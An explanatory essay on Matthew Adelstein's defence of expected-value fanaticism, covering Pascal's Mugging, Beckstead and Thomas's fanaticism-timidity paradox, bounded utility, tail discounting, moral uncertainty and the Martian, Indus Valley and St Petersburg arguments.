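# Bentham's Bulldog's defence of expected-value fanaticism and reply to Pascal's Mugging

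## What fanaticism says and why Pascal's Mugging threatens it

Fanaticism, in the philosophy of risk, is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than any guaranteed modest good. Philosophers usually raise it as an objection to expected value theory, the standard method of ranking uncertain options, because the theory seems to imply fanaticism, which looks absurd. The best-known illustration is Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment but offers no evidence.

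Matthew Adelstein, who writes the Substack newsletter Bentham's Bulldog, thinks fanaticism is true. He is a utilitarian, a theist and a supporter of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways to do good. His main text on the subject is about 20,000 words long. It appears as "Defending Expected Value Fanaticism" in the newsletter's index, *The Core Bentham's Bulldog Reader*, and as "Why I'm a Fanatic" on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several shorter posts extend the case. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (10 December 2025) argues that people who are unsure which moral view is right should behave like fanatics. "Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes" is about giving to charity, and "Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument" has two sequels answering critics and doubters.

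### The definition

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one charity will certainly save 10 lives, while another has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. Counting each life as one unit, the certain rescue has an expected value of 10 and the gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. Expected value theory therefore ranks the gamble higher, even though 99 times in 100 it saves nobody and the ten people the other charity would have saved die.

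Fanaticism extends the same trade to arbitrarily small probabilities. Adelstein relies heavily on Wilkinson (2022). *In defence of fanaticism* defines the view as the claim that for every probability ε above 0 and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. How large V must be depends on ε and v. If the sure good is saving 1,000 lives and the odds are one in a billion, expected value theory favours the gamble once the prize exceeds a trillion lives, since 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000. A fanatic can still turn down the same odds of saving a million lives, because that gamble saves only a thousandth of a life in expectation.

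In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, Wilkinson gives the example of choosing how to spend $2,000. It can go to a bednet charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The research has, say, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making an immense number of blissful lives possible. If that number is large enough, funding the research has the higher expected value, even though it means letting a child die of malaria and will almost certainly produce none of those lives.

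Fanaticism and expected value theory are different views. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use the name "recklessness" for nearly the same condition as fanaticism. They show that, given expected value theory, fanaticism holds exactly when the value of finite payoffs has no upper limit, so a person can rank options by expected value and avoid fanaticism by believing in a limit. A fanatic also doesn't have to rank options by expected value. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give an unlikely prize less weight than its probability p, replacing p with some smaller number r(p). This caution doesn't prevent fanaticism if r(p) is above zero and utility has no upper limit, because r(p) times the prize's utility can still exceed the value of any sure good.

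Adelstein often argues from cases with infinite payoffs. In the December 2025 post, he claims that a one in googolplex chance of creating infinitely many happy people is better than a guarantee of creating 10,000. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) This goes beyond Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism, which mentions only finite values. Beckstead and Thomas use the term "infinity obsession" for the view that any chance above zero of an infinite payoff is better than any certain finite payoff. They derive this view from fanaticism by assuming that an infinite payoff is better than a finite one, along with transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) and dominance (if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good). Given fanaticism, for any certain finite payoff x and any probability p above zero,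 there is a finite payoff y large enough that a chance p of y is better than x. If an infinite payoff replaces y at the same probability, the new gamble turns out at least as well whatever happens, so by dominance it is at least as good. By transitivity, a chance p of the infinite payoff is better than x.

Rejecting any of those steps would be odd, but together they lead to a new conclusion. A fanatic who goes by expected value will stop pursuing any particular finite prize once its probability is low enough, but will pursue an infinite prize at any odds unless certain that it is impossible.

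Adelstein's practical conclusions need an even stronger principle, that a higher chance of an infinite payoff beats a lower chance combined with any finite payoff. He needs it because he believes that every action has some chance of producing infinite value, so a choice between two actions is a choice between different chances of it. Beckstead and Thomas also derive this principle, with one more assumption: if A is at least as good as B supposing some proposition is true, and better supposing it is false, then A is better. Adelstein is willing to reason this way. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes him as thinking that reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future, clearly has infinite expected value.

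### The mugger

The name "Pascal's Mugging" comes from a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 19 October. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too big to write out. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

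Nobody believes the mugger, but it matters how firmly they disbelieve him. Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Describing magic powers from outside the universe takes a long program, so their probability is minute. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to the length, because a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

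Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about an AI that calculated in this way and had no instinct to dismiss the stranger's claim as absurd.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the problem as a three-page dialogue, with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim and a promise in place of the threat. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet tonight and get back a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger replies that 2,000 times the contents would then be a bargain. Pascal sensibly answers that 1 in 1,000 was his estimate for a return of 100 livres on the 10 in his wallet, and that his estimate for a return of 20,000 is much lower. As long as his confidence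 falls at least as fast as the promise rises, no promise will be big enough to make the deal worthwhile.

So the mugger tries something else. He claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of utility, and asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in a quadrillion for the powers and one in 10 quadrillion for the powers and the honesty together. He has now named his odds before hearing the offer. He has also agreed that he values happy days without limit, counts two as worth exactly twice one, and makes no deduction for risk or delay. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him. An offer of 10 quadrillion extra days would leave him level:

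10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 0

The mugger, feeling generous, offers 1,000 quadrillion:

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

Fanaticism alone would not have made Pascal hand over his money, because it implies only that for any given odds some prize is large enough. The mugger also needs the odds to stay roughly the same as he raises the prize. In Bostrom's dialogue they stay the same because Pascal gives one estimate for every promise, and in Yudkowsky's version they nearly do because huge numbers have short descriptions. Anyone who wants to defend fanaticism without paying the mugger will examine this second premise closely.

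Pascal's Mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, on which any chance of eternity in heaven outweighs whatever finite goods a believer gives up. A familiar objection to the Wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out. One can also distrust infinite values altogether, as Bostrom's Pascal does, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite stakes cancel only if the sums on each side match exactly, and *Pascal's Mugging* raises the worry that the slightest mismatch, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine which choice has the higher expected value. The Mugging therefore requires only fanaticism and finite numbers, not the infinity obsession that the Wager relies on.

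Adelstein's version blurs the difference between Pascal's Mugging and Pascal's Wager. His mugger claims to be a wizard and asks for 100 dollars in exchange for infinite utility and infinitely many happy people, with perhaps a one in googolplex chance of delivering. This is closer to the Wager, with a stranger in God's place, so a good reply to the wizard might not work against Bostrom's mugger.

### Why it is hard just to say no

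Beckstead and Thomas proved that the natural response, keeping the wallet and giving up fanaticism, has unwelcome consequences of its own. Their argument goes back to Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, and they first circulated it together as a working paper (Beckstead and Thomas 2020). In it, God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of one per cent, so every swap looks worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years and works with a probability of about 2 in 10²², and the holder dies that night.

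Anyone who ranks these tickets must accept fanaticism, accept timidity, or give up transitivity. Timidity is the view that some goods are so large that no greater payout makes up for a very slight drop in probability, so a timid person refuses at least one of the devil's swaps. Someone who gives up transitivity can say that every ticket is better than the one before, even though the last is no better than the first.

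The proof that there is no fourth option starts with any sure good and a target probability, say one in a trillion. If timidity is false, there is some small drop in probability that a bigger payout can always make up for. Suppose a cut of a tenth of one per cent is small enough. Then about 27,600 such steps lead from certainty to one in a trillion, and each step ends in a better gamble than the last. By transitivity, the one-in-a-trillion gamble is better than the sure good, as fanaticism claims. The proof doesn't use expected values, so rejecting expected value theory doesn't avoid the conclusion.

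Adelstein retells the story with a genie and a man called Dave. A great many people are suffering in a distant galaxy, and the genie offers to spare 100 of them. It then offers Dave a 99.999% chance of sparing 100,000 instead, followed by a 99.99% chance of sparing 100 million. Dave accepts each time. At around 60%, with the number of people already past 100¹⁰⁰, he refuses to go lower. The genie points out that he is giving up the chance to spare vastly more people to avoid a tiny drop in probability, and Dave gives in. Hours later he faces a 10⁻¹⁸⁹ chance of sparing Graham's number of people, a quantity far too large to write in ordinary notation.

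Timidity is harder to believe when the prize is the rescue of strangers rather than more years of one's own life. It is somewhat plausible that another billion years would add little to a life that had already lasted a billion, but much less plausible that the billionth victim's pain matters less than the first's. Dave also has no obvious place to stop, because, as Beckstead and Thomas observe, there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities.

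Adelstein's three options are not exhaustive, because he defines timidity only in terms of guaranteed payouts. Someone who treats every chance below 1% as zero would gladly swap a guarantee for a 99.999% chance of something vastly better, but would never chase a one-in-a-trillion prize, and her rankings of such gambles could be transitive. Beckstead and Thomas avoid the problem by allowing timidity to set in at any probability, so their definition counts her as timid at the 1% threshold. Adelstein can adopt their definition, since Dave, his own example, balks at 60%.

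The larger difference is in how they respond to the result. Beckstead and Thomas present it as a paradox and call all the options deeply unpalatable. They argue that fanaticism conflicts with attractive dominance principles once some gambles have infinitely many possible payouts, and that it tends towards a single-minded pursuit of infinite prizes. They think a reader might fairly become more confident that transitivity is false, though they do not lean that way themselves. Adelstein uses the same result to argue for fanaticism by elimination, calling timidity "insane" and intransitivity "also insane".

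The argument is valid, but the theorem only lists the options. Rejecting two of them requires a further judgement, that they are harder to accept than the genie's last offer. A reader may be more confident that Dave should refuse a 10⁻¹⁸⁹ chance than that he should accept every earlier deal. That reader can run the argument in reverse and conclude that one of the earlier deals was bad.

People who reason this way mostly appeal to bounded utility or risk discounting, each of which has awkward consequences. Bounded utility is the view that the value of ever more good things approaches a finite cap, so at some point in the genie's sequence the rescue is already so large that enlarging it adds almost no value. Risk discounting means ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, so the sequence ends when the probability of the rescue falls below the threshold. With a low enough cap,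 Pascal could have told the mugger that 1,000 quadrillion happy days were worth scarcely more to him than a few thousand years of them. A threshold of one in a trillion would have let him keep his wallet whatever the mugger offered.

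## Arguments from small trades, and the costs of the alternatives

Wilkinson concedes that turning down a single trade like the genie's has no obvious drawback beyond the clash with intuition. Adelstein tries to show that there are others. He gives two principles that together seem to rule out refusing any of the trades, then examines what people who reject those principles must accept in other choices.

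### Partial Dominance and 99% Independence

Partial Dominance applies when two options share the same gamble and each adds something extra. If one option's extra is at least as good as the other's and more likely, or equally likely and better, that option is better.

Adelstein applies the principle to a choice between creating 1,000 happy people for certain and a 99.9% chance of creating 2,000. Both options give a 99.9% chance of at least 1,000 people. The gamble adds another 1,000 in those same cases, while the sure option adds 1,000 only in the remaining 0.1%. The gamble's additional 1,000 people are 999 times as likely, so the gamble is better. The same reasoning favours a 99.8% chance of 4,000 people over a 99.9% chance of 2,000, and so on. After about 13,800 trades, the chance of creating anyone is below one in a million, and the number of people on offer has more than 4,000 digits.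 By transitivity, that gamble is better than a sure 1,000.

Partial Dominance is stronger than ordinary dominance, which doesn't apply here because the sure option does better 0.1% of the time. The principle relies on the assumption that an extra 1,000 people are worth the same whether they join an existing 1,000 or nobody. Someone with bounded utility rejects that assumption. Suppose her utility function is u(x) = x/(x + 1000), where x is the number of people and the cap is 1. The first 1,000 people are worth 0.5, and the next 1,000 add only about 0.17. If she maximises the expected value of u, she takes the first nine trades but refuses the tenth, which would lower her chance of success from about 99.1% to 99.0% to double the number of people from 512,000.

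Beckstead and Thomas give a sequence of trades in which refusing looks worse. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of failure, in which case it still saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each change multiplies the number saved by ten if the machine works and lowers it by one if the machine fails, which is 99 times less likely. After 1,000 changes, a failure saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Someone using u would refuse to go from a billion lives to ten billion, because the one life lost in the rare failure would outweigh the extra nine billion saved.

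99% Independence is the principle that if gamble A is better than gamble B, then a 99% chance of A is better than a 99% chance of B. Adelstein combines it with transitivity and with the premise, which he calls Increase Payouts, that for any guaranteed improvement, some gamble with a 99% chance of a vastly larger one is better. Suppose a 99% chance of 10,000 happy people is better than a sure 1,000, and a 99% chance of 100,000 is better than a sure 10,000. Then 99% Independence makes a 99% chance of a 99% chance of 100,000 better than a 99% chance of 10,000, and transitivity makes it better than the sure 1,000. After about 1,375 such steps, the chance of the payout is below one in a million, but the gamble is still better than the sure 1,000.

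People with bounded utility can accept 99% Independence, since cutting both chances by the same fraction cuts both expected utilities by the same fraction. They reject Increase Payouts because, with the function above, a sure 99,000 people are worth 0.99, and a 99% chance of any number is worth less. Tail discounters reject 99% Independence, because the extra 1% risk can push a prize's probability below their threshold. They also reject Partial Dominance at that threshold. Someone who gives up transitivity can keep all the other premises.

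### Better odds for everyone

Adelstein takes another argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which is based on each person's own odds of survival. Suppose a trillion people each hold a different number on a trillion-sided die. Only the person whose number comes up will live, so exactly one person is sure to survive. If everyone instead holds all the numbers from 1 to 100, each person's chance of survival rises a hundredfold, from one in a trillion to one in ten billion. But because they all hold the same numbers, either all trillion survive or nobody does.

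The premise is ex ante Pareto, the principle that whatever improves everyone's prospects is better. A one in ten billion chance of saving a trillion people gives each of them better prospects than a lottery that saves exactly one of them. If it doesn't matter which person survives, that lottery is as good as saving one particular person for certain, so anyone who accepts the premise must prefer the small chance of saving everyone. The same argument works for any probability p, provided the group has more than 1/p people.

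Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that people with bounded utility must give up this premise, ex ante Pareto, if they also think that the value of an outcome is the sum of individual wellbeing, because they will sometimes have to choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some. Kosonen also uses the discounting of small probabilities to argue against ex ante Pareto. A discounter can reply to Carlsmith that one in a trillion and one in ten billion are both too small to count, so the change improves nobody's prospects. That reply isn't open to tail discounters who use the ignored outcomes to break ties, since each person's tie would break in favour of the better odds. They have to say that a change can be better for every person and still be worse overall, because it will almost certainly leave everyone dead.

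### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson argues from a principle he calls Scale Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving ten people for certain, but that some prize at those odds is better than a certain extra second of life for one person. If both payoffs are multiplied until the extra second is as valuable as saving ten people, Scale Independence implies that the larger prize, still at one in a billion, is better than saving the ten, which contradicts the first assumption.

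Otherwise, no prize is large enough to make a one-in-a-billion chance of it better than even the extra second. Then there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no prize at the lower one is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one. Tail discounters accept this sensitivity to small differences in probability, while people with bounded utility reject Scale Independence.

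Wilkinson grants that a hundredth apple may be worth less than the first, but he thinks it makes no sense to say this of moral value itself. He assumes totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, a totalist can still use a bounded utility function by being averse to risk in value. On that view, value grows without limit, but the stakes affect how much risk is reasonable. Wilkinson's argument then shows how much risk aversion it takes to avoid fanaticism, and a critic of fanaticism may accept that much.

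### The costs of a cap

Bounded utility affects choices even at ordinary odds. Suppose the utility of creating x people is u(x) = x/(x + 1000). Creating 1,000 people for certain then has a utility of 0.5. Every outcome has a utility below 1, so a gamble with a 0.5 or lower chance of creating people, and otherwise creating no one, has an expected utility below 0.5. Under this function, creating 1,000 people for certain is therefore better than tossing a coin to create a trillion.

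A defender can say that value levels off much too early in this function. Replacing the 1,000 in the formula with 10¹⁵ makes the coin toss far better. But a sure 1,000 people are then worth only about 10⁻¹², so a gamble with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying off can beat them. In general, a person will accept longer odds if value levels off later.

Moving the cap also leaves a harder problem unsolved, the "lingering doubt" case from Beckstead and Thomas. It is set in a utopia with good records of a happy past, but historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide past horrors. One option modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good, which is all but certain. The other gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are forgeries. Someone with bounded utility may have to choose the second option, because if the past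 was good, the world is already so close to the cap that helping everyone barely raises its value. Suppose history contains a billion good lives with probability 99.9% and otherwise none. Under u, adding one life in the unlikely case is then worth about a thousand times as much as adding a million lives in the likely one.

Adelstein offers a similar case, which he considers decisive. It does weaken the claim that a cap protects people from chasing remote possibilities, since here the cap is the reason for chasing one. He adds that a limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, because torturing one more person would be terrible however many others were already suffering. A person could cap the value of good outcomes only, but would then be a fanatic about preventing bad ones.

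One response is to apply the cap only to the difference a person makes, ignoring the rest of history. Adelstein answers with a case in which 1,000 people each hold a different number from 1 to 1,000. Each can either create one good thing for certain or gamble, creating 100,000 if a random draw picks their number. Someone who applies u to her own contribution narrowly prefers the safe option. If everyone chooses it, they create 1,000 good things in total, whereas they would be certain to create 100,000 if everyone gambled.

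Defenders of a cap mostly point to how bad the alternative is. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who pointed out that without a cap a person would give up a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something better and death otherwise. Aumann found this about as hard to accept as infinite utility. A cap also avoids fanaticism's conflicts with dominance.

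### The costs of ignoring small chances

The simplest form of risk discounting, which ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, fails because it can give no weight to a certain benefit. If the benefit could come about in a billion equally unlikely ways, each way may fall below the threshold. The result also depends on how finely a person describes the outcomes. For example, "someone poisons my drink" may be likely enough to count even though "someone poisons my drink with cyanide" is not.

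Tail discounting avoids both problems by ignoring a fixed share of the best and worst cases, however anyone describes them. Adelstein tests it with a threshold of 1%. Option A gives a 1.01% chance of a huge good, and option B gives 10 units for certain. Ignoring the best 1% of cases leaves a 0.01% chance of A's good, so the tail discounter prefers A if the good is large enough. Adelstein then adds a 100-sided die that cancels whichever option the person chose if it lands on 78. A's chance of producing the good falls to 0.9999%, which is within the ignored 1%, while B still has a 99% chance of giving 10 units. The tail discounter switches to B, even though she knows that the options are equally worthless if the die lands on 78 and that she will wish she had A if it lands on anything else.

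Someone who changes her mind in this way is open to a money pump, a series of deals that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen calls this money pump a difficult challenge for discounters. One way to avoid it is resolute choice, making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Adelstein objects that the plan can become absurd as evidence arrives. Suppose a person first gives humanity a 1.00001% chance of settling space, and later becomes 99.9% sure that humanity has settled it. If she sticks to her original weights, she must keep ignoring nearly all the outcomes in which humanity succeeded, and may prefer a modest benefit that depends on the settlement being a hoax.

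Judging each choice separately has a different drawback. The discounter will accept every offer to multiply the prize by a million at a one in a million risk of losing it. Given enough offers, she is as likely as any fanatic to end up with nothing.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends discounting by arguing that life is too short for gambles at tiny odds to average out, so someone who cares how her life actually goes has reason to ignore them. Wilkinson finds this plausible for personal choices, but he replies that the decisions of countless people shape the world, and that enough long shots among them will pay off.

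Nicholas Smith argues that every decision rule must allow a margin of error, because people cannot calculate with perfect precision. He concludes that since one may ignore outcomes with zero probability, one may also ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule must also allow a margin of error, which raises the threshold to 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until one may ignore everything. This reply works against a single fixed threshold, but Smith seems to favour one that varies from gamble to gamble, and a varying threshold is compatible with fanaticism.

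### Tarsney's middle position

Critics of fanaticism usually picture a choice between a sure thing and a long shot. Tarsney points out that real choices more often involve a small change to a middling probability, as when one vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. A thorough opponent of fanaticism would want to hold that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough increase in the probability of a prize, however large the prize.

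Tarsney proves that this makes preferences cyclic. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, with 1,001 units of good in each. A trade removes 1,001 units from one scenario and adds one unit to all of them. Someone who prefers a sure unit to any shift in probability of 0.1% or less will welcome this trade for each scenario in turn. After all 1,000 trades, every scenario has lost 1,001 units and gained 1,000, so she is left with a certain 1,000 units, which is worse than the certain 1,001 she started with.

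People with bounded utility and tail discounters avoid the circle only because they are less opposed to fanaticism than they seem. If the chance of human extinction is 50%, a tail discounter will give up as much as an expected value maximiser for a very slight reduction in it, since neither the 50% nor the change to it lies in the tails.

Tarsney suggests having incomplete preferences. A person choosing between a sure good and a long shot at something vastly better may rank neither above the other. She can repeatedly choose the sure good, treating each choice as a commitment, and stop before her choices add up to a certain loss. She is still timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because she regards the safer option as no worse. But she isn't committed to a cap or a threshold, the two views Adelstein's objections mostly address. Tarsney doesn't claim to have answered the positive arguments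 for fanaticism.

### Being unsure which theory is right

Someone might find all of these theories partly convincing. In the December 2025 post on Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein argues that such a person should act as a fanatic anyway. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that value is bounded, and can choose one of three options:

- A gives 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- B gives 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
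- C gives a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

Adelstein ranks B above A because they are equally likely to succeed and B would produce 200,000 times as much value. He ranks C above B because, if value is unbounded, any chance of infinite value outweighs a finite amount. By transitivity, C is better than A. He thinks this conclusion holds even if the person choosing gives fanaticism only a one in ten billion chance of being true, since infinite value would make up for that small probability too.

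In the comments, Michael O'Connor objected that people can't count value as they count apples. Even if each theory assigned numbers to outcomes, he saw no reason to think the theories share a scale, and without one the claim that B is better than A has no clear meaning. Adelstein replied that he needs only judgements that one thing is better than another, not common units. In his example, creating 10,000 happy people if value is bounded is less good than creating 10 trillion if it is unbounded, which is less good than a one in a googol chance of creating infinitely many if it is unbounded. (His comment says 10 trillion "suffering people", evidently a slip.)

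The reply doesn't require exact numbers, but it still requires comparing theories. Someone who accepts O'Connor's objection will also ask why 10 trillion people on one theory must matter more than 10,000 on another. Adelstein also takes for granted how the theories should be combined. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities even when weighing moral theories will ignore C, whose overall chance of success is half of one in a googol.

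Beckstead and Thomas have a version that needs no comparisons between theories. They assume that each theory a person takes seriously ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and that her own preferences do too. They also assume that if every theory says A is at least as good as B, she doesn't prefer B, and that if one of them also says A is better, she prefers A. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

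u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight α is above zero. So if any one of the theories has no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, except in unusual cases where theories cancel out. Without that limit, she must be a fanatic, however little she believes the unbounded theory.

Beckstead and Thomas say that a reader could fairly take this as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. A person could instead follow the theory she finds most likely, which would avoid fanaticism if that theory does. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats the result as a problem for the leading proposal that people should weigh moral theories by how likely they are and how much is at stake on each. Rescaling the theories so that none dominates would help, but Baker argues that the method would then be unable to respond to high stakes, which was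 much of its appeal.

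## Whether distant events should matter, and the trouble with infinite gambles

Average utilitarians rank outcomes by people's average wellbeing. A standard objection, called the Egyptology objection, is that whether to have a happy child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because if they were happy enough, the child would lower the average. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar objection, because events they can't affect must sometimes change their choices. Adelstein considers this argument decisive.

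### The Martians' die

Adelstein replaces the Egyptians with Martians. Someone on Earth is about to roll a 100-sided die and has two options, Safe and Risky. Safe creates one happy person whatever the die shows. Risky creates 1,000 happy people if it shows 1, and otherwise nobody. The Martians will also create people based on the same roll, with nobody created if it shows 1, one person if it shows 2, two if it shows 3, and so on. Nobody on Earth can change the Martians' plan.

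| Die shows | Martians create | Total with Safe | Total with Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

With Safe, every total from 1 to 100 is equally likely, and Risky differs only in replacing the total of 100 with 1,000. Risky therefore stochastically dominates Safe, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Very few theories of risk allow a dominated option to be better. So someone who would prefer Safe if there were no Martians must either let their existence change her preference or give up stochastic dominance.

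Most people would choose Risky at these odds anyway, but the same argument works at any odds. Suppose the die has N sides, Safe creates v people, and the Martians create v more people for each higher number on the die. Risky then dominates when its prize exceeds N × v, which is exactly when its expected value exceeds Safe's. For example, a one in a billion chance of creating more than ten billion people dominates creating ten for certain.

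Beckstead and Thomas have a similar argument that doesn't need stochastic dominance. Suppose we roll a 100-sided die. Option A creates a billion people if it shows 1 to 99, and option B creates 1,000 people if it shows 100. A is obviously better. Now add a distant galaxy that contains 1,000 people if the die shows 1 to 99, and none otherwise. Counting everyone, A gives a 99% chance of slightly more than a billion people, and B gives 1,000 for certain. Anyone timid enough to prefer a certain 1,000 to a 99% chance of a billion will switch to B because of a galaxy she can't affect.

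In both cases, the distant events depend on the same die as the choice. Risky's prize comes exactly when the Martians create nobody, so it works like insurance. Someone who is risk-averse about the total number of people has an ordinary reason to value a prize more when it comes in the worst case, so she might not find it absurd that the Martians matter.

Adelstein also imagines a million copies of the person choosing, scattered across the universe, each with a separate die. Together they will create a million people if they all choose Safe, and almost certainly close to ten million if they all choose Risky. Adelstein thinks that each copy should therefore choose Risky, and that a person without copies should do the same, since copies elsewhere are irrelevant. But a non-fanatic might prefer Safe when choosing alone, because a single gamble will probably fail, whereas a million separate gambles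 will almost certainly create more people in total than Safe would. She can accept his conclusion about the group but reject his claim that the copies are irrelevant.

### The Indology argument

Wilkinson has another argument in which the distant events have no connection with the choice. He calls it the Indology objection, after the study of India's history and culture, because historians know little about the civilisation that flourished in the Indus Valley between 3300 and 1300 BCE.

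It relies on a result from *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) that enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safer option. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) proves a version of this with a distribution like this one. Suppose the net value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley could be any whole number, positive or negative. Zero is the most likely value, and each step away from zero is 0.5% less likely than the one before.

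Suppose the target for the total is 50. Safe adds one person, so it makes the difference between missing and reaching the target only if the Indus Valley contributed exactly 49. Risky makes the difference if the Indus Valley contributed anything from −950 to 49 and the die shows 1, which has a 1% chance. Whatever the target, the range of 1,000 values is more than 198 times as likely as the single value, so Risky is more than 1.98 times as likely as Safe to make the difference. Risky is therefore more likely than Safe to reach any given target. The same method works for much smaller chances of winning if the prize is larger and the uncertainty about the past is wider.

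A non-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore prefer some long shots while she is ignorant of the past. Suppose she spent years on research and learned exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. She would then add the same fixed amount to both options. Under Background Independence, a fixed amount of value that the choice doesn't affect can't change which option is better, so she would rank the options as if the Indus Valley had never existed. As a non-fanatic, she would no longer think the long shot better, whatever she had found.

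This violates Negative Reflection, the principle that if A would not be better than B under any answer to some question, then A is not better than B now. Wilkinson finds it more absurd than fanaticism that someone should need years of research to reach a verdict she can already predict. She could avoid the problem by giving up Background Independence, as people with bounded utility usually do, but then her choice could depend on what actually happened in the Indus Valley, as well as on her uncertainty about it.

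The argument may also matter in practice. Wilkinson reports that, according to Tarsney, people really are this uncertain about how much value the universe contains, because they don't know how many planets have inhabitants. If so, stochastic dominance alone favours many gambles with odds as low as one in a billion. But Tarsney finds that stochastic dominance no longer requires anyone to gamble when the probabilities are small enough.

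### Russell's bonus coin

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell thinks neither kind of argument succeeds. His objection uses the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with chance 1/2, 4 with chance 1/4, 8 with chance 1/8 and so on. Each possible payout adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every payout is finite.

We can call this gamble V and measure its outcomes in happy lives. In *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023), the published version of his paper, Russell adds two more gambles, X and Y, and an extra coin. If the coin lands heads, X yields 1 and Y yields 2V − 1. If it lands tails, X yields 2V − 1 and Y yields 1.

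| V pays | Chance | X and Y pay, in either order | X + Y | V + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 and 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1 and 15 | 16 | 16 |

Taken alone, X pays 1 with chance 1/2, because the coin lands heads half the time. It pays 3 with chance 1/4, 7 with chance 1/8, and so on. Each payout is one less than V's at the same odds, so V dominates X. For the same reason, V dominates Y.

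Suppose that adding the same distant gamble to two options never changes which is better, a principle Russell calls Separability. Since V is better than X, V + V must be better than X + V. Since V is better than Y, X + V must be better than X + Y. But X + Y always pays the same as V + V, so V + V would have to be better than itself.

Russell adapts the proof from earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, and it doesn't assume fanaticism. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks that only the number of happy lives matters must admit that distant gambles can sometimes change which option is better. Adelstein therefore can't object to non-fanatics merely because they let distant gambles matter. He has to explain why this is worse in the Mart
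ian case than in the bonus coin case.

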